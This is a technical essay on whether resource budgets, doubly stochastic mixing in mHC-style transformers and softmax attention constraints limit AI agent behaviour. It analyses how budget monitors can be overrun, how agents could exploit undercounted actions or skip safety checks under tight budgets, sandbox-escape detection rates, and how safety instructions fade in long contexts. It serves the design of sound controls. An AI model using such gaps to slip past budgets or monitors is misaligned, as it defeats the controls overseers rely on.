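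In a tree of agents, every agent can overrun its budget by one call. If ten agents each overrun by 16,000 tokens, they use 160,000 more than the ledger allows. A monitor on the whole group reduces the overrun, because once the group reaches its limit, only calls already in progress can add to the total.

The scheme with the conservation theorem has the same gap. Talluri and colleagues' tracker checks before each iteration whether the agent has used up its budget, but not whether the next call will fit. An agent that has used 9,900 of its 10,000 tokens can therefore start a call that uses 6,000 more. This means the proof relies on a property of the tracker that can fail for tokens, though it holds for iterations because each one adds exactly 1 to the count.

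The remedy is to return to the hard budget and calculate the most each action could use before permitting it. A program can count the tokens in a prompt before sending it, and it can usually set a maximum length for the response. If an agent has used 36,000 of its 40,000 tokens and the next prompt has 2,500, the program can set the maximum response to 1,500. The total then can't exceed 40,000, provided the maximum also covers any hidden reasoning. The drawback is that some responses will be cut off, and some agents will stop with tokens unused.

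Ethereum, a blockchain on which many computers run the same programs, has a stronger mechanism. As *An Empirical Study of Gas Optimization Practices in Solidity Smart Contracts* (2026) describes, every low-level instruction has a price in a unit called gas, and the sender of a transaction sets a limit on how much gas it may use. The system counts gas while the program runs and undoes all the program's changes if it exceeds the limit. The sender doesn't get back the gas already spent.

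Being able to undo an AI agent's changes matters at least as much for safety as counting the resources it uses during a run. If a monitor halts an agent halfway through reorganizing a database, the database stays half reorganized, and the monitor can't recall emails the agent has already sent. A cap can therefore cause harm by interrupting work that would have been safe if the agent had finished it.

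### Cheap actions with large effects

Talluri and colleagues argue that the limit on total resources "functionally bounds blast radius", meaning how much damage a failure can do. This is true only of damage that takes a lot of resources. A token budget limits how many files an agent can delete one at a time, but a single command can delete a whole folder using about as many tokens as deleting one file.

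A budget protects against harms that require many actions, such as sending spam or working through a long list of possible attacks, but only if each action uses up some of the budget. An agent that guesses passwords one at a time soon runs out of tokens, but an agent that writes a short program to guess a million passwords uses tokens only to write the program, unless what the program does also counts against the budget.

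These systems combine budgets with other controls. Talluri and colleagues sort tools into four levels of risk, so that an agent created to read files can't later receive a tool that changes them. They also recommend human review before an agent changes files or runs code in security-sensitive places. In Tripathi and colleagues' system, the budget is one of ten conditions an action must meet, and others cover permissions, data and human approval.

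Tripathi and colleagues tested their system on 842 actions that each broke at least one rule. They counted an action as caught if the system blocked, restricted or redirected it, or sent it for approval. The system caught all 58 actions that involved exhausting a budget or exceeding a rate limit. It also caught 121 of 128 actions that affected the outside world without the required approval, but only 34 of 43 attempts to escape a restricted environment or reach the network. It missed actions mainly because they lacked risk labels or because its classification of commands was incomplete. Budgets are easier to enforce because the system only has to compare two numbers, without working out what a command does.

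A designer can close part of this gap by limiting harm directly instead of limiting effort. In a constrained decision process, the limit can apply to anything measurable, such as the time a vehicle spends in a danger zone. The designer then has to say in advance what counts as harm and how to measure it, which is hard when the agent can take almost any action on a computer.

Limiting harm can also produce an agent that never succeeds at its task. Brahmanage and Kumar used records of real traffic to train agents to navigate ships through the Singapore Strait. Their agent had a close-encounter rate of 0.26, compared with 0.30 for the real ships, and succeeded at the task 88% of the time. Another method had a lower close-encounter rate, 0.11, but never succeeded at the task.

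### Spending everything and delivering nothing

An agent can stay within its budget but use it all without producing anything. Tripathi and colleagues treat this as a failure in itself, particularly for agents that work unattended. Their rule requires an agent to produce an artifact (a lasting output such as a draft, a ticket or a checkpoint) before its budget runs out.

The simpler version of the rule uses two thresholds. The agent can act freely while its spending is below the lower threshold. If it passes that threshold without an artifact, the system redirects it towards producing one, and above the upper threshold the system permits only actions that produce one. Once the agent has a valid artifact, it can use the rest of the budget freely.

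A stricter version sets aside enough money to produce an artifact, such as a usable draft. Suppose the budget is $10, saving a draft costs at most $1, and the agent has spent $7. If it proposes $1.50 of further research, the system permits this because 7 + 1.50 + 1 = 9.50. If it then proposes the same step again, the system refuses because 8.50 + 1.50 + 1 = 11, and the agent has to save its draft. Tripathi and colleagues prove that this rule always leaves enough money to attempt an artifact, though the attempt can still fail. The proof assumes that the cost estimates are true upper bounds, reservations are atomic and some way of producing an artifact remains available.

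Tripathi and colleagues compared their full system with a simpler one that checked only the user's role and a list of permitted tools, and that stopped agents at their budget limit. Of the 44 runs that exhausted their budgets, 18 left no artifact under the simpler system, compared with none under the full system. The measure shows only that some lasting output existed, and they say they would need further tests of quality before claiming that the work was recoverable. The full system also completed fewer tasks overall, 86.9% compared with 90.7%, although this reflects all its rules together.

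The same reserve could make caps safer. A designer could set aside enough to reverse a half-finished change, and prevent the agent from starting a change unless it has enough left to either complete or undo it.

### When the prices are wrong

A spending cap limits real resource use only if the resources are priced correctly. Ethereum's history is a useful example because its gas prices are public and attackers can profit from finding a wrong one.

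In 2016 attackers slowed the Ethereum network by sending transactions that looked up many accounts. The Ethereum Foundation's *Gas cost increases for state access opcodes* explains that operations that read stored data were priced too low for the time they took. The attackers stayed within their gas limits and paid the official price for everything they used.

The Ethereum Foundation's *announcement imminent hard fork eip150 gas cost changes* (2016) responded to the attacks by raising the prices of certain operations to match the computing work they required. As a stopgap, the foundation also advised the operators who add blocks to the chain to lower the gas limit to 500,000. A second change to the network would remove empty accounts that the attacks had left behind. The same month, *EIP-160* (Buterin, 2016) proposed raising part of the price of exponentiation from 10 to 50 gas per byte of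 the exponent, because benchmarks suggested that the operation was underpriced by a factor of 4 to 8.

Gas prices can also become wrong without anyone changing them. In *EIP-1884*, Swende (2019) proposed further gas price increases because the stored data had grown, so some operations took more computing resources than before. *Broken Metre*, by Perez and Livshits, then found that underpricing persisted. According to *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026), it showed that certain instruction patterns could use far more processor time than their gas price accounted for.

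Later measurements showed similar gaps when the system around the meter changed. Some networks built on Ethereum, called rollups, process transactions separately and publish a mathematical proof that the results are correct. *Unaligned Incentives* (2025) measured the work needed to produce that proof per unit of gas. The median instruction needed about 369 processor cycles per unit. One instruction with a very low gas charge needed over 1,000, while several operations that write to storage needed about 1 or less. Ethereum's designers set the gas charges for running programs, and those charges were a poor guide to the work of proving that the programs ran correctly.

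A limit of a million units of gas doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of computing, because the mix of operations and the gas charged for them both change. *EVM Workloads in the Wild* (Heimbach and Babel, 2026) found that writing to storage took 34.9% of the gas for running programs on Ethereum in 2025, while on Base, a network built on Ethereum, reading from storage and ordinary computation took the largest shares. Ethereum's mix moved towards Base's as Ethereum's gas limit doubled during the year. *More Meters or More Prices?* (2026) recalculated the gas for an average block under a newer price schedule and got about 45% more for the same activity.

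How well a budget limits an agent depends on the action it undercounts most. Suppose a budget counts resource use correctly on average, but one action uses 50 times more of a real resource than the budget counts. An agent that takes only that action can use 50 times the intended amount. The agent doesn't need to be hostile, because training that rewards results within a budget will favour actions that achieve a lot for the amount counted. For example, a request to rent a hundred servers uses very little of a token budget.

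Separate limits for each resource help because they stop an agent from trading unspent tokens for extra tool calls. Talluri and colleagues' six budgets work this way, and Heimbach and Babel present their measurements as support for metering several resources separately on Ethereum. But each meter still needs a sensible unit, and two tool calls can have vastly different effects. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* recommends that operators treat prices as estimates and keep checking them against measured costs. Such checks are harder for safety than for computing, because the harm from an accident often becomes clear only after it has happened.

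### How agents behave when the budget is tight

A cap changes an agent's behavior before the agent reaches it, at least if the agent knows about the cap. The agents that Mguni and colleagues trained can see their remaining budget for interventions, and each has a separate component that decides whether to intervene. They earned more reward than otherwise similar agents without that component whenever the budget was small enough to matter, but the advantage nearly disappeared when interventions were unlimited.

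Language models stay within a budget less reliably when it is only an instruction. Ye and Tan cite work on TALE, a method that puts a token budget in the prompt. It cut token use by 68% and lowered accuracy by less than 5%, but models often exceeded the budget when it was tight. Ye and Tan also cite a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that allowing an agent more tool calls improved its performance only if the agent also kept track of how many it had left.

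Ye and Tan ran their own test of tighter limits on 50 logic puzzles. The model solved 70% with no extended reasoning and 30 seconds per puzzle, and 86% with moderate reasoning and 90 seconds. Under the tight limit, 26% of runs timed out, compared with 10% under the loose one. If every timeout counts as a failure, the model gave wrong answers to about 4% of the puzzles in both conditions. The tight limit therefore mostly added missing answers, which are generally safer than wrong ones because the user can see that something went wrong.

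These experiments compare large budgets with small ones, so they don't show how an agent's choices change as a single run approaches its limit. A hard budget could make those choices less safe. Suppose an agent has to reorganize a database, which uses 3 units of its budget, and should first check that the backup works, which uses 2. With 5 units left it can do both, but with 4 it can reorganize the database only by skipping the check. An agent rewarded only for finishing will skip it, so the smaller budget has made the run more dangerous. The designer can prevent this by treating the check and the reorganization as a single action that uses 5 units, which an agent with 4 units left can't start.

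## Sinkhorn projection and the mixing of internal signals

A budget acts on an agent from outside, through software that counts what the agent uses. Other constraints are part of the model's own arithmetic and apply at every layer, for every token. A prominent example is in DeepSeek-V4, a family of language models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026. Each model carries four parallel versions of its internal signal and repeatedly mixes them using doubly stochastic matrices, which are square tables of non-negative numbers in which every row and every column sums to 1. DeepSeek adopted this constraint to keep training stable, and it works well for that purpose, but the model can still produce any behaviour that an ordinary model of the same kind could.

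### The Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm

The standard way to make a doubly stochastic matrix is the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm. It starts with a square matrix whose entries are all positive and repeats two steps:

1. Divide each column by its sum, so that every column sums to 1.
2. Divide each row by its sum, so that every row sums to 1.

The row step usually disturbs the column sums, so the algorithm has to repeat. One pass through both steps is a sweep. Here are two sweeps on the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4):

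| Stage | Top row | Bottom row | Row sums | Column sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 3, 7 | 4, 6 |
| Columns rescaled | 0.2500, 0.3333 | 0.7500, 0.6667 | 0.5833, 1.4167 | 1, 1 |
| Rows rescaled | 0.4286, 0.5714 | 0.5294, 0.4706 | 1, 1 | 0.9580, 1.0420 |
| Columns rescaled | 0.4474, 0.5484 | 0.5526, 0.4516 | 0.9958, 1.0042 | 1, 1 |
| Rows rescaled | 0.4493, 0.5507 | 0.5503, 0.4497 | 1, 1 | 0.9996, 1.0004 |
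| Limit | 0.4495, 0.5505 | 0.5505, 0.4495 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

We can find the limit without running the algorithm, because rescaling a row or column doesn't change the cross-ratio (1 × 4)/(2 × 3) = 2/3. Multiplying the top row by 10, for example, multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 10. A two-by-two doubly stochastic matrix has some number p in both diagonal positions and 1 − p in the other two, so its cross-ratio is p²/(1 − p)². Setting this equal to 2/3 gives p ≈ 0.4495.

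Sinkhorn proved in 1964 that rescaling the rows and columns of a positive square matrix can produce exactly one doubly stochastic matrix, which is the one the algorithm converges to. *Accelerating Birkhoff Projection for Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) explains that this is a projection because the limit is the doubly stochastic matrix nearest to the starting matrix, as measured by a generalized form of KL divergence (a measure of how far one distribution departs from another). By straight-line distance, the nearest one to our example would have 0.5 in every position.

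The algorithm discards the size of each row and column and keeps the cross-ratios. The matrix with rows (1, 200) and (3, 400) therefore has the same limit as our example. An n by n matrix has n² free numbers and its limit has (n − 1)², so the count falls from 4 to 1 for a two-by-two matrix and from 16 to 9 for a four-by-four one. The algorithm can still produce any doubly stochastic matrix with positive entries, since it leaves such a matrix unchanged.

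### Hyper-connections and DeepSeek's constraint

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks built as a stack of layers. A running vector called the residual stream passes through the stack, and each layer computes an output from it and adds that output to it. An early layer's output therefore remains part of the final sum, along with the outputs of later layers. This makes very deep networks possible to train.

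In 2024 Zhu and colleagues introduced hyper-connections, which replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones, usually four. At each layer the network does the following:

1. It takes a weighted sum of the streams as the layer's input.
2. It computes the layer's output in the usual way.
3. It mixes the streams, replacing each one with a weighted combination of all of them.
4. It adds the layer's output to every stream, with a separate weight for each.

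The network calculates these weights from the current contents of the streams and some learned constants, so they can differ from token to token. The extra streams let it carry more information between layers without enlarging the compute-intensive operations inside each layer.

Mixing is dangerous because the mixing matrices multiply together over many layers, so growth of 14.3% per layer compounds to a factor of about 3,000 over 60 layers. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, measured the gain of the combined mixing matrix in a model with 27 billion parameters and found that it peaked near 3,000. The gain is the matrix's largest row or column sum, ignoring minus signs. Row sums measure how much a signal can grow moving forward through the network, and column sums measure the same for the correction signals that training sends backward. The model's training loss (its prediction error)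 also jumped at around step 12,000.

The proposed remedy is manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), where the "manifold" is the set of doubly stochastic matrices. At each layer, the network exponentiates its raw mixing weights to make them positive, then runs 20 Sinkhorn–Knopp iterations.

Suppose two streams hold the values 10 and 2, and the mixing matrix has rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). The new values are 7.5 + 0.5 = 8 and 2.5 + 1.5 = 4. The mean is 6 before and after. A doubly stochastic matrix always preserves the mean, because each column sums to 1 and so each old value contributes its full amount to the new total.

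Mixing can't lengthen the signal either. The spectral norm of a doubly stochastic matrix, which is the largest factor by which it can multiply a vector's length, is at most 1. In the example, the length falls from about 10.2 to about 8.9. The bound holds because every doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices, which reorder a vector's entries without changing its length. An average of vectors of equal length can't be longer than they are.

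The product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so both guarantees hold for the combined mixing over any number of layers, by the same kind of induction as for the toy agent's budget.

### What the constraint did for training

With the constraint, the peak gain fell from nearly 3,000 to about 1.6. Exactly doubly stochastic matrices have a gain of 1 by definition, so this figure mainly measures how accurate the projection is. The training run is better evidence for the constraint. The jump in loss disappeared, the gradients stayed about as steady as in an ordinary model, and the final loss was 0.021 lower than the ordinary model's.

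Xie and colleagues also compared the three 27-billion-parameter models on eight benchmarks:

| Benchmark | One residual stream | Unconstrained hyper-connections | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| DROP (reading and counting) | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| HellaSwag (everyday inference) | 73.7 | 74.3 | 74.7 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
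| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 78.5 | 79.9 | 80.5 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 54.3 | 56.3 | 57.6 |

The average benchmark score is 53.1 with one stream, 56.7 with unconstrained hyper-connections and 57.6 with mHC, so most of the improvement comes from the extra streams and less from the constraint. With four streams, mHC added 6.7% to training time after a good deal of engineering. All eight benchmarks measure ability, and none tests whether the model is honest or refuses harmful requests.

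DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), confirms that both models in the family use mHC with four streams and 20 sweeps. The larger has 1.6 trillion parameters. In its model card, DeepSeek (2026) also lists the doubly stochastic constraint among the main changes to the architecture.

*DeepSeek-V4* reports that the loss still spiked repeatedly during training. The company traced the spikes to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers (layers that send each token to a few of many small subnetworks). The doubly stochastic constraint covers only the mixing of the streams, so it couldn't prevent extreme values that arose inside a layer. The company used other methods, such as clamping some of the values in the mixture-of-experts layers to between −10 and 10.

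### The two-channel theorem

*The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (Li, Sha and Yang, October 2026) splits the contents of the streams into two channels, the mean of all the streams and each stream's difference from that mean. It proves that a mixing matrix constrained to be doubly stochastic leaves the mean unchanged and moves nothing between the two channels.

In the example above, mixing turned 10 and 2 into 8 and 4. Suppose the layer's output is 3 and the network adds it to the streams with weights 1 and 0.5. The streams become 11 and 5.5, with a mean of 8.25. The mean has risen from 6 by 2.25, which is the output times the average weight, 3 × 0.75. In general,

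new mean = old mean + (average writing weight × layer output).

This is the rule for an ordinary residual stream with rescaled outputs, and it doesn't include the mixing matrix. The differences follow another rule. Mixing halved them from +4 and −4 to +2 and −2, and the uneven writing weights then increased them to +2.75 and −2.75.

So mHC conserves the mean only during the mixing step. Each layer then changes the mean by adding its output, as it must for the network to compute anything. The channels aren't fully independent either, because a layer reads a weighted sum of the streams, so its output can depend on their differences as well as their mean.

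### Stable signals and unrestricted behaviour

The theorem explains why mHC stabilizes signals and suggests why the constraint doesn't restrict behaviour. If the mean behaves like an ordinary residual stream, the network should be able to do whatever an ordinary transformer does.

An mHC network can reproduce the outputs of any ordinary transformer. To build one, we give the transformer four residual streams that all start as copies of the original. Each layer reads the streams with weights of 0.25 and writes its output to each of them with a weight of 1, which mHC allows. Mixing the streams doesn't change them, because they are identical and each row of mixing weights sums to 1. Each stream therefore matches the original transformer's stream at every layer, and if the final step averages the four streams, the two networks give the same output for every prompt. If the original responds to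 some prompt with a command that deletes the user's backups, the mHC network does too, even when all its mixing matrices are exactly doubly stochastic.

By the o(C) test, then, the constraint excludes no action that an ordinary transformer could take. Xie and colleagues don't suggest otherwise, since they aimed for stable training and better performance. Training could still lead the two architectures to behave differently, but nothing in the mathematics indicates that the constrained one would be safer.

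Even with the constraint, the model can be sensitive to small changes in its input. The bound on the spectral norm applies to the mixing with every layer's output held fixed, but a layer can still turn a small change in its own input into a large change in its output. Limiting that would require a Lipschitz bound on the layers.

### Differences between streams fade

The constraint prevents mixing from shrinking the mean but lets it shrink the differences between streams, which it usually does. Li and colleagues prove a minimum rate for this shrinkage. If there are four streams and every entry of every mixing matrix is at least 0.02, each matrix can be written as 8% uniform averaging plus 92% of another doubly stochastic matrix. Uniform averaging removes all differences, and the other matrix can't enlarge them. Each layer therefore leaves the differences at no more than 92% of their previous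 size, and 30 layers leave them at no more than 0.92³⁰, or about 8.2%, of their original size. Li and colleagues use a slightly looser formula, which gives a limit of 9.1%.

The streams don't become identical, because each layer writes to them unevenly, creating new differences as the old ones fade. Li and colleagues describe the extra streams as a fading memory of recent layers. With 92% survival per layer, this memory has a characteristic length of 1/(1 − 0.92) = 12.5 layers. Anything older reaches the late layers almost entirely through the mean.

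This would be a problem for a designer who wanted to use one stream as a protected channel. If an early layer writes a permission flag as 1 in one stream and 0 in the other three, then after the 30 layers of mixing described above, every stream holds between 0.159 and 0.341 of the flag. The mean of the streams still contains the flag, but the flag is no longer separate from everything else the layers have written.

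Trained models vary widely in how quickly mixing removes the differences between their streams. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *oHC*, trained a 3.9-billion-parameter model with mHC and found that the combined mixing over 24 sublayers retained only 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the sum of squared differences. But *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (2026) describes small models whose mixing matrices, beyond the earliest layers, mostly stayed close to the identity matrix, which leaves every stream unchanged. Those models relied mostly on a single stream. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) also reports near-identity mixing, in a large mHC model.

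Where training starts probably explains much of this disagreement. Guo and colleagues started their mHC model at uniform averaging, which removes differences fastest. The small models used the mHC-lite variant, which normally starts close to the identity matrix. *cmHC* (2026) tested the effect by starting mHC-lite near other permutation matrices. After 10,000 training steps, the average mixing matrix was still close to the permutation it had started near.

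### Twenty sweeps and exact alternatives

DeepSeek's version stops after 20 sweeps and ends with a row step, so its rows sum to 1 but its columns only approximately do. Whether mixing conserves the mean depends on the column sums. If we stop after one sweep in the worked example, the column sums are 0.958 and 1.042, and mixing streams of 10 and 2 gives a mean of about 5.83 instead of 6.

Li and colleagues show that, near the limit, each sweep multiplies the column error by the square of the largest fraction of any difference that survives mixing. This fraction also determines how quickly differences fade. In the worked example it is about 0.101, so each sweep should leave about 1% of the error, and one sweep does reduce the error from 0.042 to 0.0004. For a matrix that retains 95% of a difference, each sweep leaves about 90% of the error, so about 13% remains after 20 sweeps. The projection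 is therefore least accurate for the matrices that preserve differences longest. In Li and colleagues' calculations, a matrix with a memory of 5 layers took 13 sweeps to reach a column error of 0.001, and one with a memory of 50 layers took 81.

These errors also compound across layers. Xie and colleagues attribute their peak gain of 1.6 to the limited number of sweeps, and an average error of 0.8% per layer would produce that gain over 60 layers. Training can tolerate this, but a proof that assumes exact column sums doesn't apply to the matrices in the running model.

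One alternative to Sinkhorn projection is to build matrices that are doubly stochastic from the start. *mHC-lite* (2026) does this by averaging all the permutation matrices, using weights that the network computes. There are 24 permutation matrices for four streams, which is manageable, but 40,320 for eight.

*TBP-mHC* (Lyubinin, 2026) fills in the matrix one entry at a time. For each entry, it calculates the smallest and largest values that still allow every row and column to reach its required sum, and a learned number selects a point between them. This takes exactly (n − 1)² learned numbers, which matches the degrees of freedom left after Sinkhorn–Knopp. The method is slow because each entry depends on the ones before it. Lyubinin also offers a faster version that divides the matrix into blocks.

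Exactness hasn't clearly improved the models. Lyubinin measured validation losses, averaged over five small training runs, of 3.4835 for mHC with its approximate sums, 3.4874 for mHC-lite and 3.4859 for one of the new variants. In another experiment, with a single run of each, mHC-lite did better than mHC (3.2611 against 3.2695). *mHC-lite* also reports somewhat smaller and steadier gradients than mHC. The main argument for exact methods is that they guarantee exact sums, but rounding weakens this guarantee. *cmHC* notes that its matrices drift slightly from exact sums when the model runs with lower-precision numbers.

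### Rotations in place of averages

Making every row and column sum exactly to one does not prevent fading, because the theorem applies to every doubly stochastic matrix. Of these matrices, only permutations fully preserve all differences, and they just reorder the streams. A designer who wants real mixing without fading has to allow negative weights.

Guo and colleagues do this with rotations, which are orthogonal matrices and so preserve the length of every vector. For example, the rotation with rows (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) turns streams of 10 and 2 into 6.8 and 7.6. The sum of squares stays at 104, but the mean rises from 6 to 7.2, so the design conserves the sum of squares instead of the mean. For four streams, a short formula gives the rotation directly, without repeated sweeps. With optimized code it took 25 microseconds, compared with 67 for Sinkhorn–Knopp.

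They compared four models that differed only in how they handled the streams. The scores below, in bits per byte of text, measure how well each model predicts the reference answers of 16 benchmarks. Lower scores are better. A similarity of 1 means that all the streams point in the same direction.

| | Bits per byte | Similarity between streams |
|---|---|---|
| One residual stream | 1.0920 | – |
| Four streams, doubly stochastic mixing (mHC) | 1.0802 | 0.81 |
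| Four streams, no mixing | 1.0720 | 0.66 |
| Four streams, rotations | 1.0531 | 0.18 |

Surprisingly, four streams with no mixing did about as well as mHC. They did slightly better, but the difference is too small to count by Guo and colleagues' own standard. Xie and colleagues had found that, with unconstrained hyper-connections, mixing accounted for 0.022 of the 0.027 reduction in loss. Doubly stochastic mixing may lose much of that benefit. But the mHC model in this comparison started from uniform averaging, which may have put it at a disadvantage. The comparison also covers only one model size, and its estimate of random variation comes from a single pair of runs.

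In contrast to the view that mHC mixes too much, *cmHC* argues that models whose matrices stay near a permutation mix too little. In the early layers, it blends some uniform averaging into each matrix to guarantee a minimum value for every entry. Doing this in every layer would make the streams hard to tell apart. It reports lower training loss in models with up to 300 billion parameters. The two views differ partly because they describe models that were initialized differently.

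Li and colleagues point out that some orthogonal matrices preserve the mean as well as the size of the differences. However, Guo and colleagues found evidence for letting the mean and the differences mix. When they blocked this exchange in a trained model, its streams became about as similar as they would be without any mixing.

The choice between these designs makes no difference to behaviour. The identity matrix is both doubly stochastic and a rotation through an angle of zero, so a network with rotations can, as before, copy any ordinary transformer, including one that deletes backups.

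### Doubly stochastic attention

Researchers have applied the same constraint to attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. In ordinary softmax attention, each token spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens it reads from, so each row of the weight table sums to 1. The columns can have any sum, and a few tokens may attract most of the attention. Doubly stochastic attention also makes each column sum to 1, so every token receives the same total weight.

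Shahbazi, Akbari and colleagues (2025) report in *ESPFormer* that a version of this improved results in image classification, sentiment analysis and translation. Their method avoids Sinkhorn–Knopp sweeps, which take a lot of computation here because the weight table has a row and a column for every token. In *ASAP*, Tran, Milkert and Hyde (2026) keep the sweeps for training and then fit a small model that predicts the scaling factors directly. In their main test, this made the attention layer 5.3 times faster with the same accuracy. Running fewer sweeps would also save time but would leave the totals further from 1.

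Repeated averaging also causes losses among tokens. *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (2026) explains that products of doubly stochastic matrices converge to uniform averaging if each matrix mixes strongly enough. With nothing else in the network, every token would end up carrying the same information. Tran and colleagues cite work in which doubly stochastic attention reduces this collapse compared with softmax attention. The two claims are compatible because softmax attention has the same problem.

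Liu (2026), in *The Homogeneity Trap*, argues that normalization can't restore the differences between signals once they are smaller than the noise, because rescaling enlarges both equally. Liu supports this with proofs and simulations of random matrices, so it isn't clear how often trained networks reach that point.

Fixed totals do not prevent a model from ignoring a safety instruction. Every token in the instruction must receive its full share of attention, but that share can come entirely from the token itself. If each token attends only to itself, every row and column sums to 1, and the instruction has no effect on any other token.

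In a model that writes from left to right, exact doubly stochastic attention forces every token to attend only to itself. Each token in such a model can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token must give itself a weight of 1. That uses up its column total, and no later token can attend to it. The second token then has only itself to attend to, and the same reasoning applies to every token after it. If a developer put a safety instruction at the start of the prompt, as they usually do, no token after the instruction could attend to it.

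## Fixed attention totals and bounds on sensitivity

Ordinary softmax attention fixes only the row totals of the weight table, so each token's weights over the tokens it attends to sum to 1. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) describe this as a "budget of exactly one". This budget doesn't limit how much any single token can influence the model, because a token's influence also depends on the value vector that the weight multiplies.

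### How a head computes its output

Each layer of a transformer divides its attention among many heads, which work in parallel. From each token, a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it does the following:

1. It compares the token's query with the key of every token it can read, which gives each of those tokens a score.
2. It exponentiates the scores, which makes them all positive.
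3. It divides them by their total, which gives weights that sum to 1.
4. It multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results.

For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 7.39, 2.72 and 1 after step 2, and weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 after step 3.

The output is a weighted average of the value vectors, so it can't be longer than the longest of them. This holds for any scores, and so for any input. But the token with the most weight may not contribute the most to the output. Suppose one token has weight 0.99 and a value vector of length 1, and another has weight 0.01 and a value vector of length 1,000. Their contributions have lengths 0.99 and 10, so the second token contributes about ten times as much as the first. The bound still holds, but here it guarantees only that the output is no longer than 1,000.

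Most models rescale the vectors that a layer reads, which stops value vectors from growing without limit. The lengths of the value vectors still depend on a learned matrix that softmax does not constrain. The fixed total also does not favour any token over another, since a head can put nearly all its weight on whichever token scores highest. By the o(C) test, the fixed total rules out no actions.

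### Dilution in long contexts

A fixed total does have one predictable effect, which is that each token's share tends to shrink as the text gets longer. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove this for any head whose scores stay within a fixed range. Let δ be the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores, and n the number of tokens. The best-placed token has an exponentiated score at most e^δ times that of any other, and there are n scores in the total, so

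largest possible weight ≤ e^δ / n.

They also prove that the range is finite in any transformer with a finite vocabulary, so every softmax head must eventually spread its attention thinly.

The formula may not limit how much attention a head can give one token until the text is very long. Veličković and colleagues measured the range δ in the small language model Gemma 2B on about 4,000 tokens of code, and found an average of 5.69 across heads. A head with that range can give one token at most 7.4% of its attention at 4,000 tokens, and 0.03% at a million. But the widest range they found in the same model was 14.78, and for that head the formula sets no limit below 100% until the text passes 2.6 million tokens.

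This matters for safety instructions, which usually have a fixed length and come at the start of a conversation. *LaPA²* (2025) analyses a fixed-length prefix that steers the text a model generates. If scores follow the same distribution at every position, the prefix's expected share of attention is its length divided by the total length. An instruction of 200 tokens would then get 20% of the attention in a 1,000-token conversation and 0.2% in a 100,000-token one. The instruction's share can be higher than this in trained models, because they can score it more highly than other text.

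Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured dilution directly. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to find the document that answers a question when all the documents are in its context. Then they split the output of one late layer into the part from the right document and the part from everything else.

| Documents in context | Length of the layer's output | Right document's part, relative to the whole | Questions answered with the right document |
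|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 47.5 | 0.91 | 95.8% |
| 1,000 | 45.4 | 0.74 | 75.2% |
| 2,500 | 43.0 | 0.19 | 43.8% |
| 5,000 | 36.9 | 0.06 | 18.8% |
| 10,000 | 30.3 | 0.01 | 0.2% |

The attention weights sum to 1 in every row of this table, and the length of the output falls by only 36%. A monitor that checked either quantity would detect little wrong, although the layer's output has changed from mostly about the right document to almost entirely about the others. The problem also occurs in larger models. Gemini-3-flash, a commercial model tested without extra training, fell from 95.0% to 16.2% over the same range.

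Some of the loss can be recovered. When Gollapudi and colleagues multiplied the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents, the right document's share of attention at 10,000 documents rose from 0.18% to 1.9%. Adding a step that shortlists 256 documents partway through the network raised accuracy to about 20%, close to the 20.2% of a conventional search model built on the same base. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) also reduced retrieval failures by sharpening the scores. Without sharpening, the average entropy of attention in its standard model rose from 4.44 nats at 8,000 tokens to 7.07 at 64,000. These entropies are equivalent to even splits over about 85 and 1,200 tokens, so attention spread out faster than the text grew.

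Softmax dilutes attention over long texts because its weights sum to 1 and every token gets a positive weight. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with a function whose weights also sum to 1 but can be exactly zero. If only 50 tokens get a positive weight, they share the whole total however long the text is.

### Attention on tokens with little content

Many attention heads put most of their weight on an attention sink, a token that carries almost no information and is usually the marker at the start of the text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B went to the start marker on a typical prompt.

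The fixed total explains much of why heads attend so heavily to the first token. A head that responds to a particular pattern has nothing useful to add when the pattern is absent, but its weights must still sum to 1. It can add almost nothing by putting its weight on a token with a very short value vector. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) confirms that the first token's value vector is much shorter than those of other tokens. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker, which has the shortest value vector.

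Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that some tasks require softmax attention to form a sink. In the task studied, a model must output zero at every position except one marked by a trigger, where it must output the average of the tokens so far. The tokens' contents are random, so they won't reliably cancel out to zero. The model can't shrink all their value vectors to zero either, because it needs them to compute the average at the trigger. It must therefore use the start marker as a sink, giving it nearly all the attention weight. Ran-Milo shows that every accurate one-layer softmax model does this at nearly every non-trigger position, and that a deeper model must do it in at least one layer. ReLU attention can solve the same task exactly without a sink because its weights can all be zero.

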